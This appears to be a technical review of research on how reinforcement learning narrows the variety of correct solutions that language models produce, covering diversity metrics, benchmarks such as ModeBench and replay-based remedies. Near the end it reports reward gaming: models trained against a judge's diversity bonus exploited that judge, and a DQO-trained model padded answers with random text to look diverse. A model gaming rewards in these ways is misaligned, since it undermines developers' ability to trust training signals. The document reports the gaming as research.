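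The lemma entropies measure variety within a problem more directly, and they fall as α rises. But they are computed over all attempts, including failed ones, so some of the fall comes from the model making fewer mistakes. The experimenters also report a clear case of collapse, though on only one test problem, where the GRPO-trained model gave the same proof in all 16 samples.

The target is the same for every α, but its influence on the mix of correct answers nearly vanishes as α approaches 1. In the three-answer example, the divergence to the filtered model at α = 0.25 is 0.17 for the tilted optimum and 0.47 for the narrowed policy. At α = 0.999 the values are 119.0 and 119.2, and an accuracy gain of less than 0.0002 would offset the loss of most of B. The runs with α near 1 are therefore close to plain reward maximization, which rewards all correct answers equally.

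Pass@1 and pass@k scores aren't enough to determine which divergence a model was trained with, because other methods reached similar scores without changing the divergence in this way. GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) scored 60.7% at k = 1 and 87.0% at k = 256, close to the result for α = 0. A version of GRPO that gives extra credit to unlikely correct proofs scored 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as α = 0.9. The strength of the KL penalty seems to matter a lot, since Yue and colleagues found that adding one with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

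Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, combined with a model that can't represent the target exactly. They acknowledge that the path of optimization could also be responsible, and suggest testing this by starting with a small α and raising it during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at the high α throughout, the path would matter. If the two models ended up the same, the more likely cause would be the best policy that the model can represent. They left this experiment for future work. They also note that their evidence comes mainly from one base model and one kind of task.

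### A sharper policy that solves more problems

Pass@k can also improve when training makes a policy deliberately less varied. The modified DPO that Omura and colleagues proposed, H-DPO, has the same objective as Soft Preference Learning, with an entropy coefficient of γβ. (The paper's own symbol for γ is α, but it is unrelated to the α-divergence.) In this notation, the optimum is proportional to

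π_ref(y)^(1/γ) exp(r(y)/(γβ)).

Omura and colleagues mostly used γ below 1, which sharpens the policy, while Slocum and colleagues wanted to flatten it. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, lowering γ from 1 to 0.8 reduces B's probability from 0.176 to 0.138 and raises the ratio of A to B from 4:1 to about 5.7:1. But accuracy also rises, from 0.881 to 0.916, so pass@k increases at every k.

Sharpening can help even on problems that a model usually gets wrong. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 0.20 and 80 different wrong answers have 0.01 each. If we raise every probability to the power 1.25, as γ = 0.8 does, and rescale, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.35. The correct answer gains because the remaining probability is spread over many wrong answers. If a single wrong answer had a probability of 0.80, the same change would make the correct answer less likely.

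Omura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat preferences and drew 200 answers to each test problem. At temperature 1, sharpening the policy by lowering γ from 1 to 0.8 cut entropy from 1.32 to 0.98 and made responses more similar by every measure they used. The sharper models still had better pass@k overall on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, sharpening made almost no difference at large k, and above k = 100 the best results came from γ = 1.1, which flattens the policy. Omura and colleagues suggest that variety helps on programming problems because they have many valid solutions. Another possible reason is that scores at such large k depend mostly on problems the model rarely solves.

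Sampling temperature complicates this result. Ordinary DPO had its best GSM8K coverage at a temperature of about 0.5 for most values of k, while the γ = 0.8 model did best at temperature 1 when k was large. A model whose answers vary less at a fixed temperature can be sampled at a higher temperature before its answers get worse. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the sharper models had higher entropy than DPO at the same accuracy.

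Comparing H-DPO at γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01 with ordinary DPO at β = 0.009 helps identify what caused the improvement. The reward enters both optima as exp(r/0.009), so the two targets differ only in the power applied to the reference policy. H-DPO scored 28.8% on GSM8K and 29.6% on HumanEval, compared with 25.1% and 26.4% for DPO with β = 0.009, whose GSM8K coverage was no better than that of DPO with β = 0.01. The difference in GSM8K accuracy could be due to chance, but the HumanEval difference is about twice its standard error. If these gains are real, they came from sharpening the reference policy rather than from giving the reward more weight.

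## Counting distinct correct solutions with a program

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark for detecting losses like that of B in language models. Every problem has several correct solutions, and a program checks each answer and identifies the mode of each correct one.

### Five tasks with labeled solutions

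The last column gives the average number of known modes per problem at the easiest level, with the range in brackets. The lists of known modes may leave out some valid solutions.

| Task | What the model writes | What defines a mode | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | Missing colors, so that no two connected points match | The colors chosen | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | An expression that uses each given number once and equals a target | The calculation, whichever way round each sum or product is written | 4.5 (2–8) |
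| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself | The four divisors returned | 229 (16–1,512) |
| MathIR | A series of moves from a menu that solves an equation for x | The equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 (8–40) |

For the MathIR problem x/2 − 9 = −1, adding 9 and then doubling is one mode, and doubling and then adding 18 is another, although both give x = 16. One Python problem uses the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, which have 4, 2, 2 and 2 suitable divisors, so it has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. Two functions written differently count as the same mode if they return the same four divisors.

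Some of these distinctions are finer than most people would draw. In Countdown, for example, (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) count as different modes. When d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated some analyses with coarser definitions, most of their results held, but the Python results were sensitive to the change. Treating a divisor and its partner (such as 2 and 9 for 18) as the same choice reduced one of the gains of their own training method from 0.43 extra solutions per problem to 0.08.

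ModeBench has five difficulty levels, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per task. Level 2 adds a fourth missing color to the graphs and a fourth number to Countdown. For Levels 3 to 5, the experimenters adjusted the problems, ignoring diversity, until Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were about as accurate on them as the 0.5-billion-parameter model was on Level 1. They didn't manage this for MathIR at Level 4.

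### From distinct@K to PCMD

The obvious measure is distinct@K, the expected number of different correct modes among K samples. Let μ be the model's accuracy on a problem and q_c the share of its correct answers that belong to mode c. One sample lands in mode c with probability μq_c, so K samples all miss it with probability (1 − μq_c)^K. Adding up each mode's chance of appearing gives

distinct@K = Σ [1 − (1 − μq_c)^K].

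PCMD leaves accuracy out. Given two correct samples, the probability that both belong to mode c is q_c², so the probability that they belong to different modes is

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c².

The two measures can disagree even in the three-answer example.

| Policy | Accuracy | distinct@2 | distinct@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.83 | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.23 | 1.79 | 0.32 |
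| Narrowed | 0.881 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.022 |

A and B have shares of 0.80 and 0.20 under both the reference policy and the optimum, so PCMD is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32 for each. But distinct@K is higher for the optimum because the optimum is correct more often. With two samples, even the narrowed policy, which almost never produces B, finds more distinct solutions than the reference. Coverage@64, used in the bandit test of CoKL, depends on accuracy in the same way.

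D'Aliberti and colleagues estimate PCMD as the fraction of pairs of correct samples in which the two samples belong to different modes. This estimate is unbiased as long as a problem has at least two correct samples. They also convert PCMD to an effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD), which is 1.47 for the reference policy and 1.02 for the narrowed one.

PCMD requires at least two correct samples per problem, which excludes many hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has only a 48% chance of producing at least two correct answers in 32 tries. One 7-billion-parameter model trained on MathIR got none of its 4,096 test answers right, so its PCMD could not be computed.

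Two models can therefore have PCMD scores based on different problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems, each in two equally common ways, and then learns to solve the other half in one way each. Its average PCMD falls from 0.50 to 0.25, even though it hasn't lost a mode on any problem. The same issue affects one of the paper's comparisons, in which leading commercial models had a mean PCMD of 0.232 and a small open model that could answer only 27% of the problems had 0.570.

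PCMD also gives little weight to rare modes. If 90% of a model's correct answers fall in one mode and 1% fall in each of ten others, its PCMD is 0.19. If the model lost nine of the rare modes and split its correct answers evenly between the two remaining modes, its PCMD would rise to 0.50.

Testing for mode-seeking with PCMD requires a baseline score. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy has the same PCMD as the starting model, because the ratios among correct answers are the same. But a policy can match that score without being optimal. If it swapped the shares of A and B, it would still score 0.32 while giving A far less than the optimal policy does. Because the program labels every mode, a tester could instead compare each mode's share before and after training.

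### Fewer modes after training

In the main experiments, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models on each task with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. MaxRL gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. The researchers used five random seeds, and in each run they made eight passes through the training problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. They then sampled 32 answers to each test problem at temperature 1.

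For Qwen2.5-3B, PCMD was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. In Python, the starting model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO that number fell to as few as 22. This count is weaker evidence than PCMD because it would also fall if the model got more answers wrong. Averaged over tasks, PCMD fell by 51–65% for the two larger models and by about 99% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

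Part of these declines could have come from a change in which problems had at least two correct answers. To check this on graph coloring and PantryPlan, the experimenters drew 64 new answers per problem and included only problems with at least two correct answers both before and after Dr. GRPO. PCMD fell in all 30 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point, which covered three models on both tasks. Training therefore made the models repeat themselves more on problems they could already solve in these two tasks.

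### A model that is always right

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered each of the 128 Level 3 graph problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had used the known colorings equally often. In a larger test on 32 of these problems, the 512 answers per problem contained an average of 1.72 different colorings.

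This is strong evidence of concentration, but it doesn't identify the cause. The experimenters had no earlier checkpoint to compare with and didn't know the reward or the reference policy. The model could have learned to prefer one coloring by imitating examples, before any reinforcement learning. It could also follow a fixed procedure in its reasoning, such as giving each point in order the lowest color allowed, which would produce the same coloring every time.

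Reasoning and temperature settings also affected the results. Turning off explicit reasoning raised Grok 4.3's PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.226 to 0.145. With reasoning off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of distinct correct solutions in eight answers from 0.67 to 1.15 and lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%.

### How equal rewards can produce one winner

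The winner-takes-all account explains how training can make a model favor one correct answer even when all correct answers earn the same reward. A common answer appears in more samples than a rare one, so it receives more reinforcement in total, which makes it even more common.

For a policy with independent logits, trained on reward alone, the gap between the scores of two correct answers A and B grows at the rate

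(1 − μ)[π(A) − π(B)].

This is the equal-reward case of a formula that Sinha and colleagues derive for exact gradients. The formula gives the following path for very small steps from the reference policy in the three-answer example.

| Accuracy | Ratio A:B | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4:1 | 0.32 |
| 0.88 | 9:1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 30:1 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 93:1 | 0.02 |

The policy loses most of its diversity while learning to avoid C, the wrong answer. The factor 1 − μ then slows this loss. Near perfect accuracy, the ratio only about triples each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten.

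Exact gradients would preserve a perfect tie between A and B, but random sampling breaks it. In Lochab and colleagues' 20-answer problem, GRPO concentrated on one of the three correct answers in all five runs, even when all three started out equally likely. It settled on the first answer in three runs and on each of the others in one. When the starting ratio was 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, it settled on the answer that started out most likely every time. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that when a policy chooses among several equally good options, GRPO without a KL penalty and with small enough steps eventually settles on a single option with probability 1.

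A rare mode seldom appears in new samples, and d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that its expected update shrinks toward zero along with its probability. In their simplified model, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL follow the same average path at different speeds, so MaxRL's extra weight on rare successes doesn't protect rare modes. That weight depends on how seldom the model solves the problem, regardless of which solution it uses.

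These derivations treat each solution as a single choice, but a language model writes its solution in steps. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studies these steps in Countdown, where a computer can list every solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, saved eleven checkpoints, and tracked what share of the solutions appeared in the model's samples. They also grouped solutions by their first operation and the numbers it used. Their simplified theory predicts that training narrows the choice of first operation much more than later choices. If so, a model that stops choosing a particular first operation could lose every solution that starts with it.

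The mechanism may be different in Python, because some functions work on more problems than others. All Level 1 numbers are at most 96, so a function that returns the first of 2, 3, 5 and 7 that divides its input solves every problem. A model that reuses one function everywhere earns the most reward with a general one like this. That could narrow the model's answers without any feedback from sampling.

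The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B suggest that early luck mattered more. After Dr. GRPO, each run gave a single repeated answer to each Python problem. The pass@8 scores reported for two of the five runs were 0.172 and 1.000. The average over all five was 0.338, which is what four runs at 0.172 and one at 1.000 would give, so most runs had apparently converged on a function that solves few of the problems. They had little chance of moving away from it, because a group of identical answers provides no gradient and only 1.5% of the Python groups during training contained both correct and wrong answers.

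### Was the target already narrow?

An already narrow target, the competing explanation from GX-Chen and colleagues, can't by itself explain the declines on ModeBench, because with equal rewards, a policy that had reached its target would have the same PCMD as the starting model.

PantryPlan gives the clearest case. Qwen2.5-0.5B started with a PCMD of about 0.91, and Dr. GRPO reduced it to 0.000. With an added KL penalty of β = 0.3, PCMD ended at 0.931, close to the starting value, as the formula for the optimum predicts, and Pass@8 was 0.825. The network could evidently represent a varied policy and learn one when the penalty was strong enough.

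This result also contradicts the strongest version of the winner-takes-all account, Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable when training maximizes expected reward, whatever the regularization. A KL penalty gives the objective a unique optimum, and when that optimum is diverse, training can get close to it. A weak penalty may act too slowly for this to happen, as in the runs where a model had to answer 1 or 2.

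A strong penalty limits accuracy on problems that the reference policy rarely solves. At β = 0.3, if the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the exact optimal policy solves it only 2.7% of the time. On MathIR, the same penalty left pass@8 at 0.207.

A narrow target could still explain the results for other models, such as those trained on human preferences with a small β, or those that training had already narrowed before RLVR. GPT-5.6 Sol could fit either explanation.

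### Replaying solutions the model has found

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried to interrupt the feedback loop by storing solutions. Their replay method keeps one example of each mode that the model finds for a training problem, up to 16 modes. It then adds a loss that makes all the stored examples for a problem more likely, with equal weight:

−(1/k) Σ log π(e_c)/|e_c|,

where k is the number of stored modes, e_c is the example for mode c and |e_c| is its length in tokens. A mode no longer has to appear in new samples to be reinforced. The comparison runs did the same storage and scoring but set the replay gradient to zero.

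The table gives averages over the five tasks for Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with Dr. GRPO.

| Training | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 passes, 16 samples per problem | 0.444 | 0.004 |
| 12 passes | 0.434 | 0.013 |
| 24 samples per problem | 0.435 | 0.008 |
| Replay in proportion to past successes | 0.583 | 0.133 |
| Replay of one stored solution per problem | 0.707 | 0.218 |
| Replay of all stored modes equally | 0.796 | 0.372 |

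(Another comparison in the paper puts pass@8 for the last method at 0.748.)

The second and third rows are useful because they leave the objective unchanged. In the earlier four-answer example, more training restored the policy's lost diversity because the policy had a varied target to return to. Here, 50% more training restored almost no diversity, which makes sense if no penalty pulls the policy back. Larger groups reduce random imbalances between modes but don't remove the advantage of common answers, which is present even with exact gradients.

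Lowering the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value increased diversity slightly. PCMD reached 0.062 on graph coloring and 0.077 on PantryPlan. Both tasks also ended with higher pass@8 than at the standard rate, so the extra diversity didn't come only from the model learning less. This is direct evidence that the optimizer affects how many modes survive, though the effect is small compared with replay's.

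Replay's much larger gains are harder to attribute to the optimizer, because the added loss has a target of its own. If each stored example stands for its whole mode, and length is ignored, the loss equals

−log P_B + log k + KL(u‖π_B),

where P_B is the total probability of the stored modes, π_B is how the policy divides that probability among them, and u is an even split. The last term is a forward KL toward the even split. Replay can therefore make a model more varied than the filtered model, and its success doesn't show what a better optimizer would have done with the original objective. It does show that the network could be both more accurate and more varied than standard training left it.

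Storing only one solution per problem comes closer to isolating the optimizer's effect, because the added loss then has no term that favors a second mode on the same problem. This version still achieved 58% of full replay's gain in PCMD, probably in part because it keeps producing gradients when new samples are all right or all wrong. The stored solutions may also preserve some of the early model's variety. Each comes from whichever mode the model found first, so across 384 problems they roughly sample how the model originally divided its correct answers. Learning from that sample would resemble minimizing a forward KL toward the filtered model.

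In another test, the experimenters stored all the modes but rehearsed them in proportion to how often they appeared in new samples. With eight samples per problem, equal weighting produced 0.32 more distinct solutions beyond the first than this frequency weighting did, with no clear difference in pass@8. Frequency weighting still gives more training to the modes the policy already samples most often, so one would expect this difference if the feedback loop causes much of the loss of diversity.

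Replay can't preserve a mode that the model never produces. On MathIR, PCMD reached only 0.018 even with full replay, although every problem has at least five known modes.

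## Judging whether solutions use different approaches

ModeBench's programs can identify modes because d'Aliberti and colleagues chose tasks with a fixed rule for which solutions count as the same. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such rule, so *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests common diversity measures against people's judgments of which solutions are the same.

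Approach-level diversity is variation in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions use different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three ways: their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), how they set up the problem (such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly), or their viewpoint (such as coordinates or classical geometry).

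The word "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. One of their problems gives a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15 and asks for the length of an angle bisector. Six correct solutions all start with the same theorem, which divides the opposite side into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then apply a formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. A reader could reasonably count three approaches because the solutions finish differently, or one because they share the first step.

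### What people agreed on

Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 problems from the MATH training set. They labeled two pairs per problem as sharing an approach and two as using different ones. Two annotators from a group of 17 with engineering-related degrees judged each pair independently. The annotators agreed on 64 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16.

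On a set balanced like this, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 80% agreement is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect. Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. In those two subjects, human judgments are a much less reliable standard for testing any measure of approaches.

The researchers compared the labels with two common measures, one based on shared two-word sequences and the other on the distance between embeddings. Both measures sometimes scored solutions with the same approach as different, and solutions with different approaches as similar. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant but did the algebra differently, and both measures scored them as less similar than two solutions that used different methods but similar notation.

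Different approaches are hard to detect partly because most correct solutions share text, such as the restated problem, routine setup and the format of the final answer. For each word in a solution, the researchers calculated the share of correct solutions to the same problem that also contained it. The median problem had an average overlap of 61%. Both measures were much worse at detecting different approaches on problems with overlap above the median.

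Rewording causes the opposite mistake. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. After these small changes, pairs that used the same approach were further apart than the original pairs that used different approaches. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since rewriting the different-approach pairs would probably have increased their distances too. But it shows that the same distance may mean something different after training changes how a model writes.

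### A language model as the judge

People can't label every solution from every checkpoint, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. In early trials it split solutions too readily, so they instructed it in the final prompt to merge groups when the difference is unclear or mostly a matter of presentation. GPT-5.2 sorts long lists in batches of up to eight solutions, then sorts one representative from each group again. If it wrongly merges two approaches in the first round, the second round can't separate them.

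The judge matched the human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%). These included 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed, so it must have matched only 6 of the 16 difficult pairs that the researchers had to settle, which is no better than guessing.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 68 pairs, but it matched 57 of the 64 clear ones and 11 of the 16 contested ones. The two judges must therefore have disagreed on at least 10 of the 80 pairs. Judges with the same overall accuracy can differ on which solutions count as different approaches.

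### Telling two approaches from three

A test of approach diversity needs problems that the model can solve in several ways. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose four plans for each problem and kept a plan only if Qwen3-4B could follow it to the correct answer. They then kept the problems with at least three plans that GPT-5.2 judged distinct, which gave an evaluation set of 469 problems from the MATH training set.

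Only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K problems passed the same filter, compared with 33% of the MATH training set and 49% of OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. The GSM8K comparisons described earlier therefore had little chance of detecting the loss of a solution approach, even if they detected changes in wording.

The researchers then tested whether each diversity measure could rank two sets of four correct solutions. In Tier 1, one set used a single approach and the other used two. Tier 2 compared two approaches with three, and Tier 3 compared three with four. They tested word overlap, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and a measure that compares embeddings of individual reasoning steps. All four measures did well in Tier 1 and much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. The pattern held for three base models and several embedding models, and also on OlympiadBench.

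The researchers conclude that the measures can't detect fine differences in approach. But for measures that average over pairs, part of the drop comes from simple arithmetic, because four solutions form six pairs and the test divides the solutions among approaches as evenly as possible.

| Approaches among four solutions | Pairs with the same approach | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|
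| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |

Going from one approach to two changes four pairs, while each later step changes only one. Average distance therefore has a quarter as much signal in Tiers 2 and 3, even if it separates individual pairs just as well. When the researchers tested single pairs, accuracy was in a similar range to Tier 1, which fits this explanation. Whatever the cause, average distance will often give the wrong answer about whether training has cut a model from three approaches to two.

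### Counting approaches with cov@N

Lee and colleagues' own measure, cov@N, is the expected number of different approaches among N correct solutions to a problem. To estimate it, they draw more correct solutions than they need, say M of them, and have the judge sort them into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. Now suppose we choose N of the M solutions at random. There are C(M, N) possible choices, and C(M − n_i, N) of them contain nothing from group i. Group i therefore appears with probability 1 − C(M − n_i, N)/C(M, N). Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of groups:

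cov@N = Σ [1 − C(M − n_i, N) / C(M, N)].

For example, if 64 correct solutions form groups of 60, 3 and 1, a random sample of 16 is certain to include the largest group, and includes the second with probability 0.58 and the third with probability 0.25, so cov@16 is 1.83. The estimate is unbiased only if the judge would group a smaller sample the same way it grouped the full set.

Because cov@N is computed only from correct solutions, it doesn't rise just because a model makes fewer mistakes. At N = 2 it equals 1 + PCMD, since two correct solutions use at least one approach and use a second with probability PCMD. If A and B in the three-answer example were approaches, cov@16 would be 1.97 for the tilted optimum and 1.17 for the narrowed policy. Moderate losses are harder to see at N = 16. Halving B's share of correct answers from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers cov@16 only to 1.81, while PCMD falls from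 0.32 to 0.18.

### Fewer approaches after training

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH for 100 steps. Besides GRPO, they tested methods that reward diversity. DQO, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), rewards groups of responses whose embeddings are spread out. DIVER, from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), gives correct answers a bonus for differing from the others in text or equations. The pass@k figures are percentages.

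| Training | 3B pass@1 | 3B pass@32 | 3B cov@16 | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@32 | 7B cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 | 19.1 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.85 | 31.9 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 | 38.4 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 | 39.4 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

For the 3B model, GRPO raised pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4% and lowered cov@16 from 2.30 to 1.79. Pass@32 alone would have shown no sign of narrowing. However, pass@32 was measured on OlympiadBench at temperature 0.7, and cov@16 on 150 MATH problems at temperature 1.

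The evidence that cov@16 falls for the 3B model is fairly strong. Across three training seeds, GRPO averaged 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and every diversity-aware method also ended well below the base model. With Claude as the judge, the drop was smaller, from 2.13 for the base model to 1.79 for GRPO. After 200 steps, GRPO's score had fallen to 1.45.

Differences between the trained 3B models are much less certain. DIVER with equations had the highest cov@16 of the four methods according to GPT-5.2 and the lowest according to Claude. In the 7B runs, all three diversity-aware methods scored lower than GRPO, but the researchers report repeated seeds only for the 3B model.

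The tilted optimum would keep the base model's mix of correct approaches. If the judge grouped the solutions correctly, the GRPO runs were mode-seeking relative to that optimum. The scores don't show whether the optimizer or the model's limits caused this.

DIVER did increase the variety it was trained to increase. To see where the extra variety came from, the researchers wrote textual diversity as

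αd_same + (1 − α)d_different,

where α is the share of solution pairs that use the same approach, and d_same and d_different are the average text distances within and between approaches. Between steps 25 and 100, 81% of the gain came from a higher d_same. The model had mostly learned to write the same approach in more ways.

These results leave out difficult problems. The researchers included a problem only if every 3B checkpoint, including the base model, produced at least 16 correct solutions in 64 tries. The base model therefore had to solve each problem in at least a quarter of its tries, which almost always excludes the rarely solved problems where Zhou found GRPO's pass@k losses. The test also can't detect cases where training produced a first approach to a problem that the base model couldn't solve.

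The comparison in *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It uses only MATH500 problems that all the compared models solved, with the same number of correct solutions from each method. On those problems, GRPO with a bonus for entropy among correct answers produced more distinct strategies than GRPO alone.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether using several approaches helps a model find the right answer. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct written plans and drew 16 solutions per problem. When the solutions came from four plans instead of one, majority-vote accuracy rose from 58.1% to 64.9%, and pass@16 rose from 81.7% to 86.2%.

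The direction of the pass@16 result follows from probability. Suppose one plan works half the time and another never works. Sixteen tries with one of them, chosen at random, produce at least one correct solution about 50% of the time, while eight tries with each do so 99.6% of the time. Spreading tries evenly over plans can't lower the expected pass@k, and raises it whenever the plans' success rates differ. The experiment adds a measurement of how large the gain is.

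### Counting clusters of similar text

A related measure, UCC@k (unique correct count), comes from Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, which proposes a new way to limit each training update. Its formula looks almost the same:

UCC@k = Σ [1 − C(n − s_j, k) / C(n, k)],

where s_j is the size of the j-th cluster of correct solutions. But n counts all samples, including wrong ones, so UCC@k rises with accuracy, as distinct@K does.

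*QUATRO* describes the clusters as groups of semantically identical answers, but it compares solutions using TF-IDF cosine similarity. This score measures overlap in wording, with more weight on rarer words, so it cannot detect when two solutions make the same argument in different words.

The published scores suggest that each cluster is far narrower than an approach. On MATH500, the model trained with the new method had a UCC@256 of 97.2, meaning about 97 supposedly unique correct solutions to an average problem. Its UCC@128 was 50.0, or 51.4% of that. A cluster containing one solution has a 50% chance of appearing in a random 128 of the 256 samples, and a larger cluster has at least a 75% chance. At least 94% of the clusters must therefore have contained a single solution.

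UCC@k can still reveal differences that pass@k misses. GRPO and a similar algorithm, GPG, had nearly the same MATH500 accuracy (70.0% and 69.0%) and pass@256, but their UCC@256 scores were 16.2 and 73.3. GPG's correct solutions were evidently much less repetitive, but a judge or a person would have to check whether they used more approaches.

*EliteReplay* (2026) uses a similar measure to count unique correct strategies. It also measures retention, which is more directly relevant to mode-seeking. For problems where the base model found at least two strategies, retention is the share of those strategies that the trained model still produces. Even an unchanged model would usually score below 100%, because a second set of samples can miss rare strategies by chance. Comparing the trained model's retention with that of a second set of base-model samples would correct for this.

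### When the judge supplies the reward

Developers might try rewarding a model for the number of approaches a judge counts. Lee and colleagues replaced DIVER's bonus with one from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge, using the same prompt as before. If the judge grouped n correct solutions together, each received a bonus of 1/√n, a smoothed version of 1/√n, or 1/n. The 1/n bonuses for a problem add up to the number of groups, so a policy gains as much by getting the judge to split one approach into two groups as by finding a second approach.

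The table gives cov@16 for the 3B models according to three judges. Of the judges, only Qwen3.5 was used in training, and only for the models in the last three rows.

| Training | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.30 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| DIVER, text | 1.52 | 1.76 | – |
| Judge bonus 1/√n | 1.43 | – | 1.66 |
| Judge bonus, smoothed | 1.50 | – | 1.79 |
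| Judge bonus 1/n | 1.49 | – | 1.71 |

According to GPT-5.2, all three bonuses left the model with fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen3.5 for the base model and for GRPO, but fewer for every model trained on Qwen3.5's judgments. With the 1/√n bonus, cov@16 fell by 38% according to GPT-5.2 and by 18% according to Qwen3.5. The researchers conclude that the policy learned to exploit Qwen3.5's preferences, producing solutions that Qwen3.5 judged distinct while the real range of approaches shrank.

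That is the most likely explanation, but the gap between judges isn't conclusive. For DIVER with the text bonus, Claude's count was 0.24 higher than GPT-5.2's, although neither judge had been involved in training. The gap in the last three rows is about the same size, so judges' counts can differ this much for other reasons. The policy also gained little on Qwen3.5's count, where only the smoothed bonus clearly beat GRPO. Human labels for the pairs on which the judges disagreed would help settle the question. Whatever the explanation, none of the three bonuses preserved approaches according to the independent judge.

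The DQO paper reports a more obvious case of gaming. When trained on GSM8K with a reward for the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add random text, which made the embeddings of its responses more diverse. Giving less diversity credit to responses unrelated to the question didn't fix this, because the model then added text that was superficially related to it. The problem didn't occur when a reward model scored the whole response.

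Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, report more success using a judge during training. Their method gives less weight to solutions whose strategy is common among the samples for a problem. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k, averaged over k up to 64, was 0.160 with this method and 0.116 with GRPO. They also compared solutions to 20 AIME problems by hand with lists of human solution methods. With 32 samples per problem, the trained model covered more methods than the starting model on 4 problems and the same number on 16.

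The hand check avoids the judge used in training, but it doesn't include a GRPO model. The number of methods found in 32 samples also rises with accuracy, so the gain could partly reflect more correct answers. These results don't rule out the kind of narrowing that Lee and colleagues found among correct solutions.

A judge can also choose training examples instead of scoring the policy's samples. In *ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026), once the model solves a problem reliably, it tries a different method. A judge checks that the new solution is sound and distinct, and the model trains on it together with one of its earlier solutions. A different judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then counted the methods among correct solutions and found an average of 0.25 more per MATH problem for this model than for one trained with GRPO.

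Late in training, pass@1 was 55.5%, compared with 69.7% for GRPO. This lower accuracy left fewer correct solutions in which to find different methods, so comparing equal numbers of correct solutions would probably have shown a wider gap in the number of methods.
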